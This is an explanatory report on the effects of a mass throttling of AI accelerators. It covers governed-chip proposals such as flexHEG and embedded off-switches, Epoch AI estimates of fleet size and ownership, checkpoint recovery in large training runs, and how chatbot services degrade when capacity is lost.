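# What would happen if a large share of the world's AI chips suddenly stopped working

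## The event in question and the chips it could reach

In a mass throttling of AI accelerators, a single cause slows or stops many of the world's AI chips at the same time. An AI accelerator is a chip designed for the arithmetic AI models use, which is mostly multiplying very large tables of numbers. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) of the American company Nvidia. Google designs its own TPUs, Amazon has Trainium, and AMD and China's Huawei make others. Companies install accelerators in data centres by the tens or hundreds of thousands. No fault has yet stopped a large share of them together, so any estimate of the consequences relies on partial evidence. The first step is to establish how many accelerators are running, who owns and uses them, and how many a single mistake could reach.

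Accelerators are used mainly for training and inference. Training produces or improves a model, which is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Thousands of chips process text, images or other data and adjust those numbers step by step until the model's outputs improve. A large training run can take months. Inference means running a finished model, as when an accelerator in a data centre computes the answer to a question someone has asked a chatbot. People lose a service they are using as soon as inference stops, whereas a halt in training delays a future model.

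### Chips with rules inside them

Accelerators of the same make already share a weak point in their firmware, the low-level code that operates a device. Many will run only firmware that the manufacturer has cryptographically signed, so one bad release could affect every chip that installs it. Some proposals for governing AI would add another shared weak point through governed accelerators, which are chips with built-in rules about what they may compute. Some authority could change those rules after the chips have gone into service.

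The best-developed proposal is the "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee", or flexHEG, which Petrie and Aarne (2025) worked out for the British research agency ARIA in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. It is meant to let an AI developer prove to a regulator or a rival country what it is doing with its chips, without revealing trade secrets. A guarantee processor, on the chip itself or on a component next to it, monitors the accelerator's work and checks it against the current rules, such as a cap on the number of arithmetic operations that a group of chips may spend on a training run. It can also block the accelerator from working, so that promises about future use can be enforced. A secure enclosure around this hardware guards against tampering. The milder version of the enclosure only preserves evidence of a break-in, while the stronger version permanently disables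 the accelerator before an intruder can extract the secret keys or get round the rules.

An update can change the rules, but it takes effect only when enough stakeholders, named in advance, have authorised it. Different kinds of update may need different approvers, and an update may change the conditions for accepting later ones. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), a companion report on treaties between states, adds limited lifetimes for updates, to keep every participant on a current version, and a baseline ruleset as a fallback.

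A second design goes deeper into the silicon. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, would scatter thousands of small circuits called security blocks across each accelerator and give each block some simple but essential job, such as addition or the routing of data. Every block keeps a counter, its usage allowance, which works as follows:

1. The counter stands at zero when the chip powers on.
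2. The block generates a random number, and the chip's owner passes it to an authorising body.
3. That body signs a licence that is valid for that number alone. Once the block has checked the signature, it raises the counter by a set amount.
4. Each operation lowers the counter by one.
5. At zero the block halts the logic it controls. A chip with parts missing computes wrong results, so the whole accelerator is useless until new licences arrive.

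This is a dead man's switch, meaning the chip stops unless it keeps receiving approval. Petrie chose this design because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a stolen chip in a shielded room with no internet connection. As a result, a working chip also stops if its approvals stop arriving.

A scheme like this could disable many chips at once in several ways. For example, the approvers might sign a flexHEG update meant to cap very large training runs, but an error in the code that adds up operations could make ordinary inference register as a forbidden run. Every guarantee processor that installed the update would then function as designed and stop a healthy accelerator. The signatures would not prevent this, because they prove only who approved the rule, not that it is correct. Petrie and Aarne sensibly include keeping false positives rare among their design goals, but it is still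 only a goal. In the international version, for blocs of countries that distrust each other, they sketch a device with two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, that locks down when their outputs differ. A bug in either processor would then be enough to lock the device.

A missed licence would take effect more slowly. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, to give engineers time to repair a broken connection or deliver licences by satellite link or on physical storage devices. Routine traffic would still be heavy. One of his calculations assumes a million chips with a thousand blocks each and two licences per block per day, which comes to two billion licences daily. Because the counter returns to zero at power-on, a data centre could not use its chips again after a power cut until the authorising body responded.

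The most serious case is the loss of the signing keys. Manufacturers would build the matching public keys into the circuit, so nobody could replace them later, and Petrie accepts that destroying every signing key would permanently disable the chips. He proposes keeping encrypted backups in several countries or regions. Using separate keys for separate batches of chips, which he recommends as protection against theft, would also limit how many chips one loss could affect. Petrie also accepts that a flaw in the blocks could stop legitimate use, but he expects the industry's usual methods of checking circuit designs to keep that risk down. Those methods do not remove a tradeoff in the design. He wants several independent kinds of block on each chip so that an attacker has to defeat all of them, but a fault in one kind may be enough to stop the chip for its legitimate owner.

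Recovery could be difficult even with ordinary firmware. Petrie and Aarne explain that devices with rollback protection run only firmware whose version number is higher than a value stored in secure memory. This keeps attackers from reinstalling an old release with a known vulnerability. But if a faulty release has already raised the stored value, operators cannot return to the previous version and have to wait for the manufacturer to sign a newer one.

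Both designs were proposals when they appeared, flexHEG in April 2025 and the embedded off-switch that September. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, but their timetable for building it into accelerators is slower. They allow one to four years to add the changes to all leading designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones in work on the most capable models. At a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years, a manufacturer that had started in April 2025 would finish between early 2029 and early 2033, so purpose-built governed accelerators are unlikely to make up more than a small fraction of the fleet in late 2026. Firmware is the exception, because it can be installed on chips already in service, and Petrie and Aarne describe a version that needs occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator. The rest of the inventory therefore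 mostly concerns ordinary chips. Their shared weak points today are the vendor's firmware and the cloud company's control software, and governance rules would add another.

### What decides the harm

Whatever the cause, five variables settle how bad the event is: the share of accelerators it reaches, the depth of the slowdown, its duration, the warning that operators get, and which owners it hits. Three of them multiply together. Let *N* be the capacity of the operating fleet, *s* the share that the fault reaches, *d* the depth of the slowdown (1 for a complete stop, 0.2 for a chip that loses a fifth of its speed) and *t* the time it lasts. Then

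computing lost = *N* × *s* × *d* × *t*.

The formula is useful for tallying lost computing, but losses of the same size can have different effects. The world loses the same amount of computing per hour whether a tenth of all accelerators stop or all of them run 10 percent slower. But some services may vanish completely if chips stop, while most users might notice only slower answers if chips slow down. The effects also don't grow in proportion to duration, since a company can put off an hour's work far more easily than a month's. A governed accelerator might also fail for only some kinds of work. Petrie suggests that later versions could license only particular models or workloads, and a mistake in such a system might stop all training while inference continued, or the reverse.

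The formula doesn't account for how much warning operators get. If an authorising body stops issuing licences on Monday and the existing ones last until Wednesday, operators have two days to save their work and move customers elsewhere. A bad rule, however, can take effect as soon as it arrives. The formula also doesn't account for who owns the affected chips, which may matter more than anything else. A fault of a given size could mainly affect the systems that choose advertisements for a social network, or a company whose chatbot serves about a billion people.

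To compare different kinds of harm, this report uses the same reference case throughout. In it, half of the world's operating accelerators stop completely and without warning for one hour, three days or thirty days, and the loss falls evenly across all owners and makes of chip. The case is an illustration, not a forecast, and has no probability attached.

### How many accelerators there are

The fullest public counts of AI chips come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Because a small chip from 2022 is far less powerful than a large one from 2025, Epoch AI counts chips in H100-equivalents. The H100, made by Nvidia, was the most widely used AI accelerator in 2023 and 2024. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the institute divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips. 8-bit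 numbers are a compact format now common in AI work. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts worldwide sales up to the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. Not all of these were running, because chips take weeks or months to go from sale to first use. About 16 million were operating at the end of the year if the lag was one quarter, or about 12 million if it was two. The cloud company CoreWeave reported installation times of roughly three months in May 2025 and weeks by the end of the year, which supports the shorter lag. But the lag could be longer than installation times suggest, because Nvidia may book a sale before the chips reach the cloud company, for instance when it sells to a firm that assembles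 servers.

Chip companies do not consistently publish how many units they sell, so Epoch AI mostly estimates sales from reported revenue. It estimates an average price for each model from analysts and press reports, then checks the result against company disclosures. Most of its 90 percent intervals for a given chip and quarter span a factor of about 1.5 either side of the central figure. Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia numbers, because Nvidia has disclosed total shipments of its main product lines, and least confident in its Amazon numbers. It leaves out smaller manufacturers. It also does not subtract chips that owners have retired, but thinks this makes little difference while the fleet is growing so fast. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records the correction in April 2026 of an error that had inflated the ownership figures by around a million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent.

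H100-equivalents compare chips by their specifications, but actual performance also depends on memory and software. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, and it can mislead for inference. According to Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the world's capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps, rose 4.6-fold in a year when computing capacity as usually measured rose 2.6-fold. A count in H100-equivalents therefore understates how much more inference the newer chips can do, and how much would be lost if they stopped working.

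All these figures age quickly. Epoch AI's trend for quarterly sales since 2022 shows growth of 3.3 times a year, with a 90 percent interval of 2.7 to 4.1, and the total stock about tripled during 2025. Growth has since eased a little. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. His *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google with TPUs, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026. Their combined capacity equals a tenth of what all makers had sold by the end of 2025.

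The newer rate gives a rough figure for the present. If the stock tripled to 20 million in 2025, chipmakers sold about 13 million H100-equivalents that year. Selling two and a half times as many in 2026 would add 33 million, for a total of a little over 50 million by the end of December. With the same lag of one or two quarters, about 33 to 42 million of those would be running.

Later calculations nevertheless use a fleet of **15 million H100-equivalents**. This is the operating fleet at the end of 2025, rounded towards the estimate that assumes the shorter lag. That date also matches the best figures on owners and users. Multiplying by 2.5 gives an approximate value for late 2026. In the reference case, half of this fleet, or 7.5 million H100-equivalents, stops. The loss is 7.5 million H100-hours if the event lasts one hour, 540 million if it lasts three days and 5.4 billion if it lasts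 thirty. Rental prices can be used to convert these hours into money.

### Who owns them and who uses them

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. To divide Nvidia's sales among them, Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts from Nvidia's statements that roughly half of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest customers. It splits that half using analysts' estimates and checks the result against each customer's capital spending. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's capacity, not counting smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

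Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the computing capacity added worldwide since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China. If only the American government required governed accelerators, and the requirement covered every chip in the country, a faulty rule could in principle reach that entire 72 percent.

Owners and users are often different companies. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, rent almost all the accelerators they use from cloud companies. Google and Meta own huge fleets, but their AI laboratories get only some of the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the following estimates for five leading laboratories in December 2025. The last column compares each estimate with the fleet of 15 million.

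| Laboratory | H100-equivalents in use (median) | 90% range | Share of 15 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 12% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 11% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 8% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 7% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million, or 41 percent of the fleet. The ranges come from Monte Carlo simulation, in which the modellers give each uncertain input a spread of plausible values, draw from those values many times, and see how much the results vary.

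OpenAI's figure is among the more reliable ones. The company disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of electrical capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts that power into chips by assuming that OpenAI's purchases followed Nvidia's sales mix. The main doubts are whether the 1.9 gigawatts includes cooling and other overheads, and how long new chips took to come into use. A separate estimate based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion gives 1.64 million, close to the first. The evidence on Anthropic is weaker, resting largely on a memo to investors in which OpenAI, its chief competitor, put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. The figures for DeepMind and Meta are hard to define because outsiders cannot see how the parent companies divide their chips. The allocation of chips also changes over time. During 2026 Anthropic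 agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with the equivalent of some 300,000 H100s, from xAI, now called SpaceXAI.

Nearly 9 million H100-equivalents remain outside the five laboratories, and nobody has published a full breakdown of how they are used. Epoch AI says they are probably used by smaller model developers, to run openly downloadable models, and for AI in images, sound, biology and robotics. Recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see, are certainly a large use. In mid-2025, they took up about half of Meta's accelerators, according to outside estimates. Google says about half of its machine learning capacity goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as businesses that use Google's own models.

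The kind of loss a stoppage would cause depends on how the laboratories divide their chips between building models and running them. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI used about half of its computing in 2025 for research and development and about half for inference. In 2024 the research share was larger, and most of it went to experiments rather than the final training of released models. Anthropic spent most of its 2025 computing budget on research and training. If all five laboratories split their chips evenly, which is a guess for the other three, about 3 million H100-equivalents were serving users at the end of 2025 and about 3 million were being used to develop future models. The reference case would remove half of each.

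### How far a single fault could spread

Real faults affect chips that have something in common, such as make, generation or operator, so they would not be spread evenly the way they are in the reference case. The inventory allows a rough calculation for three such faults.

| Fault confined to | Share of operating capacity | H100-equivalents out of 15 million |
|---|---|---|
| All Nvidia accelerators | about 65% | 9.8 million |
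| Nvidia's newest generation in 2025 (Blackwell) | 27–35% | 4.1–5.2 million |
| Google's entire fleet | about 25% | 3.8 million |

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, out of the world's 20 million. A fault common to all of them would be larger than the reference case. It is also the least likely of the three to be complete, because Nvidia's fleet includes several generations of chips, run by many operators who may not all install the same software on the same day. Such a fault would affect AI companies unevenly. OpenAI runs mostly on Nvidia chips and could lose nearly all its computing power. Anthropic would keep much more, since Amazon's Trainium chips probably accounted for about half of its electrical capacity at the end of 2025 and Google's TPUs for some of the rest. Google would keep most of its fleet, because almost 4 million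 of its roughly 5 million H100-equivalents are TPUs.

A fault in Google's own control software would stop DeepMind, Google's recommender systems and its cloud customers, including Anthropic. OpenAI would lose little because it rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Google is the largest single owner, so a fault confined to one company's fleet could reach at most about 25 percent of the total.

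The newest generation's share of installed capacity depends on the installation lag, because the latest chips are the most likely to be still uninstalled. In Epoch AI's quarterly sales table, Nvidia's Blackwell chips account for about 5.7 million of the 16.5 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of September 2025, or 35 percent. By the end of June, they accounted for 3.5 million of 12.6 million, or 27 percent. Blackwell's share of installed capacity at the end of the year was therefore 35 percent if the lag is one quarter and 27 percent if it is two. Nvidia had sold about 2.5 million Blackwell chips by the autumn of 2025, which was roughly 12 percent of all the accelerators in the table but over a third of the total computing power.

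The leading laboratories' computing capacity is even more concentrated in the newest generation of chips. Epoch AI infers that OpenAI had about three older Hopper chips for every two Blackwells at the end of 2025. Since each Blackwell counts as 2.5 H100s, Blackwells provided over 60 percent of OpenAI's capacity, about double their share of the world fleet. Manufacturers cannot build a guarantee processor into a chip they have already sold, so governed accelerators with integrated rules would arrive as a new generation, and an early mistake in those rules would most affect the companies that had bought the most of those chips.

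## Interrupted training runs and recovery from checkpoints

When chips stop in the middle of a training run, its owner loses some of the work, plus all the time until the chips are running again. The lost work is usually tiny compared with the downtime, because operators regularly save a copy of the run, called a checkpoint, and restart from it. They do this often, since a large run may suffer a failure every few hours or even every few minutes. But these failures are mostly isolated, and some of the newest recovery methods depend on that.

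### Why one chip stops the rest

The largest models don't fit on one accelerator. In 2024 Meta trained the biggest version of Llama 3, which has 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), on up to 16,384 H100 GPUs. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a setup in which 128 GPUs shared each copy of the model and 128 copies ran side by side.

In each training step, every copy of the model processes a different batch of text and works out how the parameters should change. The copies then combine their results and all make the same update. This is called synchronous training, because no copy starts the next step until all of them have finished the current one. If a GPU fails, its copy can't finish the step and the other 127 copies wait. Operators usually can't continue without the failed GPU. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar,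 Varma and colleagues, 2026) explains that the communication software typically needs a complete list of participants when a job starts.

A checkpoint has to contain everything the run needs to continue exactly where it left off. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026) put this at 14 bytes per parameter in *TierCheck*. Two bytes hold the version of the parameter used in most calculations. The other 12 hold a more precise version and two running averages that the training algorithm uses to decide how much to adjust the parameter. For Llama 3 this comes to about 5.7 terabytes. The software also has to record its place in the training data so that it doesn't repeat or skip any.

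A conventional restart has six stages, according to AWS's *Checkpointless training on Amazon SageMaker HyperPod*, a technical post from Amazon's cloud business:

1. The control software detects the failure and ends the job on every machine.
2. Every process starts again, finds the others and sets up connections to them.
3. Each process fetches its part of the latest complete checkpoint.
4. The machines that supply training data find their place and refill their buffers.
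5. The job runs a slow first step, while it allocates memory and compiles code.
6. It repeats the steps it had completed since the checkpoint.

The whole cluster waits for each stage of recovery to finish. Salpekar and colleagues timed several of these stages at Meta. Finding replacement hardware could take five minutes if the job returned all its GPUs to Meta's internal cloud and then requested them again. Setting up connections took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. The first training step after a restart could take several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal step.

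### How often to save

Saving too often wastes time, but saving too rarely means repeating more work after a failure. Let *c* be the time a save takes, *M* the mean time between failures and *t* the interval between saves. The share of time lost is then roughly

*c*/*t* + *t*/(2*M*).

The run spends *c*/*t* of its time saving. A failure is equally likely at any point in the interval, so on average it destroys half an interval of work, which accounts for *t*/(2*M*). The total is smallest when

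*t* = √(2 × *c* × *M*).

Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* derives the Young-Daly rule, which approximates the best interval between checkpoints. At that interval, a run spends as much time saving checkpoints as repeating lost work. The approximation holds only if failures are much further apart than saves.

Meta recorded 466 interruptions over 54 days of training Llama 3. It had planned 47 of them, for maintenance or to change settings. The other 419 were unexpected, an average of one about every 3.1 hours. Problems with the GPUs or their memory caused roughly six in ten of the unexpected interruptions.

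Meta's paper doesn't give the length of a save or the interval between saves. Epoch AI estimates that a save took about 2.5 seconds, based on the amount of data and the 2 terabytes per second that Meta's storage could sustain. For a save of that length, the rule gives an interval of 236 seconds, or about 4 minutes, so an abrupt stop would lose two minutes of work on average. Across 16,384 GPUs, that is about 550 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one GPU working for an hour). If the same GPUs then sat idle for three days, the delay would waste about 1.18 million GPU-hours, over 2,000 times as much as the lost work.

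The real interruptions took up more time than this, because the rule leaves out the restart. Meta reports that over 90 percent of elapsed time went into useful training. If that was also true of the 54 days, the 466 interruptions took up less than 130 hours, or an average of at most 17 minutes each. Automation handled nearly all of them, and engineers had to intervene significantly only three times.

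### Larger runs and spare machines

By 2025 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, had reduced the losses further. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-month run on 9,600 GPUs that spent up to 97 percent of its time on useful training. ByteDance's system saves the run's state after every step, copying it into each server's main memory and SSD and placing a backup on another server. In tests on up to 16,384 GPUs, a save delayed training by 0.04 seconds or less, compared with 7 to 13 seconds for a conventional save. ByteDance also keeps a few servers on standby, already checked and loaded with the right software. Engineers can change the training code without rebuilding the whole job, which reduced the wait from 768 seconds to 65 on 16,384 GPUs.

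Failures become a more serious problem at 100,000 GPUs, where Salpekar and colleagues report one every 18 minutes. A synchronous restart takes up to 10 minutes, even after much work to shorten it, which leaves 8 minutes in every 18 for training, or 44 percent. They instead divide the GPUs into groups of several thousand, each with its own copy of the model, so that when one fails, the others can continue while it recovers. This cuts the stall after each failure to 3 minutes and raises the share of time spent training to 80 percent.

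These results seem to conflict with Epoch AI's conclusion that failures would not become critical until a run had about 70 million GPUs, mostly because the two count different things. Epoch AI's limit compares the time between failures with the time it takes to save a checkpoint, but restarting takes far longer than saving. Even the 44 percent figure may be optimistic, because it leaves out repeated work. *PHOENIX* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a run that saves every 100 steps, at 20 seconds a step, would have to repeat nearly 17 minutes of work after an average failure. With failures 18 minutes apart, such a run would often fail again before its next checkpoint.

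Meta has also studied how many spare machines to keep. *Sparing Strategies to Minimize Reliability Impact on Large Training Jobs* (Quirk, Lennie and Ardestani, 2026) models a cluster of 1,024 racks with 72 GPUs each, or 73,728 in all. Each rack has 36 trays of two GPUs. In the model, each tray fails on average once every 20,000 hours and each rack has a rack-level fault once every 10,000 hours, so something in the cluster breaks about every half hour. Repairs take 24 hours. The best design in the paper leaves 8 GPUs idle in every rack and keeps another 1.4 percent of capacity as spare racks. Even with this design, only 68.5 percent of total GPU time goes into useful training.

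Under their assumptions, redoing lost work accounts for only a small part of the delay from a failure. With a checkpoint every 250 seconds, the average failure destroys about two minutes of progress. Detecting the failure takes another minute, and restarting takes six.

### When many machines fail at once

Wan and colleagues sized ByteDance's reserve of spare servers on the basis that servers in large runs usually fail independently and very rarely several at a time. They estimate each server's daily failure rate, calculate how many are likely to fail at once, and keep enough spares to cover 99 percent of cases, which means four spares for 1,024 servers. The worst case in their tests is a broken network switch that cuts off 32 servers. In the reference case, the same cluster could lose the equivalent of 512 servers, and the spares would be just as likely to fail as the rest.

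Storing checkpoints in other machines' memory also relies on the assumption that servers fail independently. If a server fails once in 8,000 hours, as Epoch AI supposes, the chance that it fails during a given 10-second step is about one in 3 million. With independent failures, the chance that two particular servers both fail during that step is about one in 8 trillion, and a third copy makes the risk smaller still. But adding copies does not make it less likely that an update stops every server holding one.

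Whether a checkpoint survives a mass throttling depends on where its copies are stored and what happens to the servers. ByteDance's copies are in main memory and on SSDs, which are separate from the accelerators, so both should survive if only the accelerators stop. If technicians then have to restart the servers, perhaps to install repaired firmware, only the copies on the SSDs will remain. Copies held only in the accelerators' own memory are the most likely to be lost.

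Remote storage is the safest place for checkpoints. Han and colleagues note that a power or cooling failure across a rack wipes the memory of every server in it, so a run whose backups are all in that rack can recover only from remote storage. Their system puts the second copy in the same rack as the first because this is faster and whole racks rarely fail. It sends complete checkpoints to remote storage less often.

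In a mass event, therefore, the interval that matters is the one between checkpoints in durable storage, which may be much longer than the interval between copies in memory. Xie and colleagues give intervals of 100 and 1,000 steps as examples of common practice. At 20 seconds a step, these are 33 minutes and 5.6 hours. The table shows these intervals applied to a run the size of Llama 3.

| Interval between surviving checkpoints | Average work lost | Loss on 16,384 GPUs | Share of three idle days |
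|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 2 minutes | 550 GPU-hours | 0.05% |
| 33 minutes | 17 minutes | 4,600 GPU-hours | 0.4% |
| 5.6 hours | 2.8 hours | 45,500 GPU-hours | 4% |

Three idle days use up far more GPU-hours than repeating the lost work at any of these intervals. But a one-hour stoppage idles the chips for only 16,400 GPU-hours, and a run that saved to durable storage every 1,000 steps could lose nearly three times as much in repeated work.

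Advance warning would help a lot. *TrainMover* (2024), a paper on moving jobs between machines, distinguishes scheduled maintenance from unexpected crashes. If a save takes seconds, a few minutes' warning should be enough to write a final checkpoint.

### Amazon's "checkpointless" recovery

In December 2025, Amazon released to customers a recovery method that seems to eliminate the need for checkpoints. According to AWS's *Introducing checkpointless and elastic training on Amazon SageMaker HyperPod*, Amazon used it to train its latest Nova models on tens of thousands of accelerators. A machine that fails gets the current state of the run directly from a healthy one, so the job doesn't have to return to an old checkpoint. In Amazon's tests on 2,304 H100s, recovery took less than 2 minutes instead of 15 to 30.

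Despite its name, checkpointless training sometimes still needs a checkpoint. According to AWS's technical documentation, *In-process recovery and checkpointless training*, the run must keep at least two complete sets of the training algorithm's records on different groups of machines. After a failure, the software checks whether the surviving machines agree on the current step and hold a usable copy of those records. If they don't, it loads a checkpoint from storage. The whole job has to restart after a catastrophic failure, and AWS gives the example of several machines failing at the same time.

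Amazon's method therefore speeds up recovery from isolated failures, but recovery from a mass failure still requires a stored checkpoint. The danger is that a customer takes the name literally and rarely saves to durable storage. Other companies also rely on healthy machines for recovery. Huawei's *Process-Level Online Recovery* describes how servers with Ascend chips send the saved state to a repaired server.

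### Chips that stop but keep their memory

A governed accelerator might stop computing without losing the data in its memory, in which case the run could in principle resume exactly where it stopped. Something similar already happens on a small scale. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites ByteDance's finding that restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7 percent of failures in 19 large jobs, and a study of 256 GPUs in which it fixed 73 percent.

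With ordinary software, the data in a GPU's memory belongs to the training process and disappears when that process ends. The software also treats a long silence as a failure. Wan and colleagues give a default limit of about ten minutes for a widely used training library, so a one-hour pause would probably end the job even if every chip kept its memory. Kim and colleagues avoid this by having a separate program hold the data while a second training process waits to take over. On up to 72 GPUs, their system recovered 3.6 to 6.5 times faster than the best alternative based on checkpoints. However, they introduced one failure every ten minutes and did not test stopping half the cluster at once.

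Petrie's embedded off-switch could block the circuits that move data around a chip, making the contents of memory inaccessible until a new licence arrived. Switching the machine off and on, the usual remedy, would erase the memory and reset the licence counter to zero.

Automatic recovery could also make things worse. When ByteDance's system finds that a GPU is unavailable, it immediately removes the server from the job and looks for a replacement. If training fails again, it runs diagnostic tests, then tries a restart, and then undoes recent changes to the training code. These steps are sensible for ordinary faults, but after a bad firmware release they could remove thousands of servers from service and undo harmless code changes before anyone identified the cause.

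### Slow chips and wrong answers

Partial throttling can slow training by more than the share of computing lost, because a synchronous run moves at the pace of its slowest chip. If 1 percent of the chips lose a fifth of their speed, the whole run can slow by about a fifth, although the formula *N* × *s* × *d* × *t* gives a loss of only 0.2 percent.

Slow chips can also be hard to find. *EROICA* (2025), a paper on a troubleshooting tool, describes a job in which over 300 GPU processes on more than 40 servers ran abnormally slowly. The chips were throttling themselves for 10 milliseconds or less at a time, too briefly to trigger Nvidia's built-in alerts. At ByteDance, an Nvidia diagnostic program unexpectedly slowed GPUs by removing a limit that engineers had set on the chips' frequency.

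ByteDance looks for faulty servers by comparing servers with one another and treating the largest group that behaves alike as healthy. That works when only a few servers are slow. If an update slowed most of them by the same amount, this method would treat the slowed servers as healthy, and engineers would have to notice that the whole run was slower than before. A large drop in speed would be obvious, but a drop of 1 or 2 percent might not be, since Llama 3's training speed varied by that much over the day as midday heat affected the GPUs.

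Chips that return wrong answers could be the worst case for training. The copies of the model combine their results at every step, so an error on one GPU can spread to all of them. In a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions caused by numerical errors to seven servers, and some of the investigations took days. Wan and colleagues found that Nvidia's diagnostic tool caught only 70 percent of the faults that silently corrupt data. If a faulty update introduced such errors, every checkpoint saved after it would be suspect. The run might have to go back several days, and redoing the lost work could then take about as long as the delay itself.

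### Reinforcement learning and unfinished tasks

The Llama 3 figures come from pretraining, in which a model learns from a fixed collection of text. Developers now follow this with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. These runs can last weeks or months, according to *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025). Some machines generate the attempts, and others, called trainers, update the model. The trainers fail much more often than the machines that generate attempts.

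Ordinary checkpoints save the trainers' work but not the unfinished attempts. *Laminar* (2025), which describes a system for large reinforcement-learning runs, notes that one attempt at a complex task can take hours and that a machine failure destroys all unfinished work on that machine. If each attempt took four hours and machines started them at different times, a sudden stop would destroy about two hours of work on each machine, on average. If 16,384 GPUs were all generating attempts, the loss would be about 33,000 GPU-hours. That is 60 times the loss in the Llama 3 example, but still under 3 percent of the GPU-hours lost if the same GPUs sat idle for three days.

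The loss may also affect what the model learns. *Belayer* (2026), a paper on training agents, reports an experiment that deliberately introduced failures at a low rate. The failures affected about 9 percent of attempts, and the model's test results during training were visibly different. This may be because long tasks are more likely to be interrupted, so the model gets less practice at them. A single mass stoppage should matter less than failures throughout a run, as long as the machines can start the same tasks again. Resuming tasks halfway is harder, because operators would also need to restore each agent's files and programs to their state at that point.

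### Thousands of jobs restarting together

Even once the chips work again, the jobs can't all resume immediately. Reading a checkpoint takes longer than writing it, because every copy of the model needs the data. Epoch AI roughly estimates that reading one takes 5 minutes for Llama 3 if a single job uses the whole storage system. Ten jobs of that size restarting together on the same storage would need about 50 minutes, and a hundred would need over eight hours. AWS says that in a conventional restart, thousands of processes may also contact a single server at once to find each other, and the congestion can add tens of minutes. Amazon's method lets them connect directly.

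Smaller jobs would have to queue. Xie and colleagues note that on busy academic supercomputers, a job that crashes already has to rejoin a crowded queue. ByteDance's platform, which has over 200,000 GPUs, handled 778,135 training jobs in three months, or about 8,500 a day. If it lost half its capacity for three days, about 13,000 jobs could be waiting by the end, in addition to those the fault had interrupted.

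A company could use its surviving chips in the meantime, but not always easily. Amazon's "elastic" training lets a job shrink by dropping whole copies of the model, which works well if the fault has left some copies intact. If the fault has disabled half the chips at random, only one eight-GPU server in 256 would still have all its chips working. Operators would have to assemble working groups from the remaining chips and redistribute the checkpoint among them.

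Published tests of recovery systems restart one job at a time, so the delay when many jobs restart at once can only be guessed. A few hours seems plausible for a large company. That would add little to a three-day stoppage but could turn a one-hour stoppage into the loss of most of a working day.

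## Outages of AI services and what they show about lost capacity

A training run can pause until its chips come back, but people using a chatbot notice within seconds when it stops answering. AI companies often have outages and publish explanations of some of them. Most of these outages have nothing to do with AI chips, but in a few, a service lost chips while people were using it. Those few are the closest anyone has come to observing a mass throttling on a small scale.

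### What happens when a service runs short of chips

A request to a chatbot first passes through ordinary computer systems that check who the user is, fetch the earlier conversation and pick a group of AI chips with the right model loaded. The chips work on many requests at once, and each request takes up some of their memory until its answer is complete. When the memory is full, new requests wait in a queue.

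Suppose a fleet of AI chips can answer 100 requests a second and normally receives 80. If half the chips stop, the fleet can answer only 50, and the queue grows by 30 every second. After 50 seconds, 1,500 requests are waiting, so a new one faces a wait of 30 seconds. Many programs give up on a request after a fixed period, called a timeout. If the timeout is 30 seconds and the fleet keeps working through the queue in order, it will soon be computing answers only for users who have already left, even though half its chips still work.

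Retries make the overload worse. People try again, and a lot of software resends failed requests automatically. If the fleet rejects excess requests at random and each rejected request is resent once, the 80 requests a second become about 129 attempts, and 61 percent of the attempts fail. With up to three retries each, there are about 230 attempts a second, nearly three times the normal traffic. The same number of people get answers, but the systems in front of the chips must handle far more traffic and may fail too.

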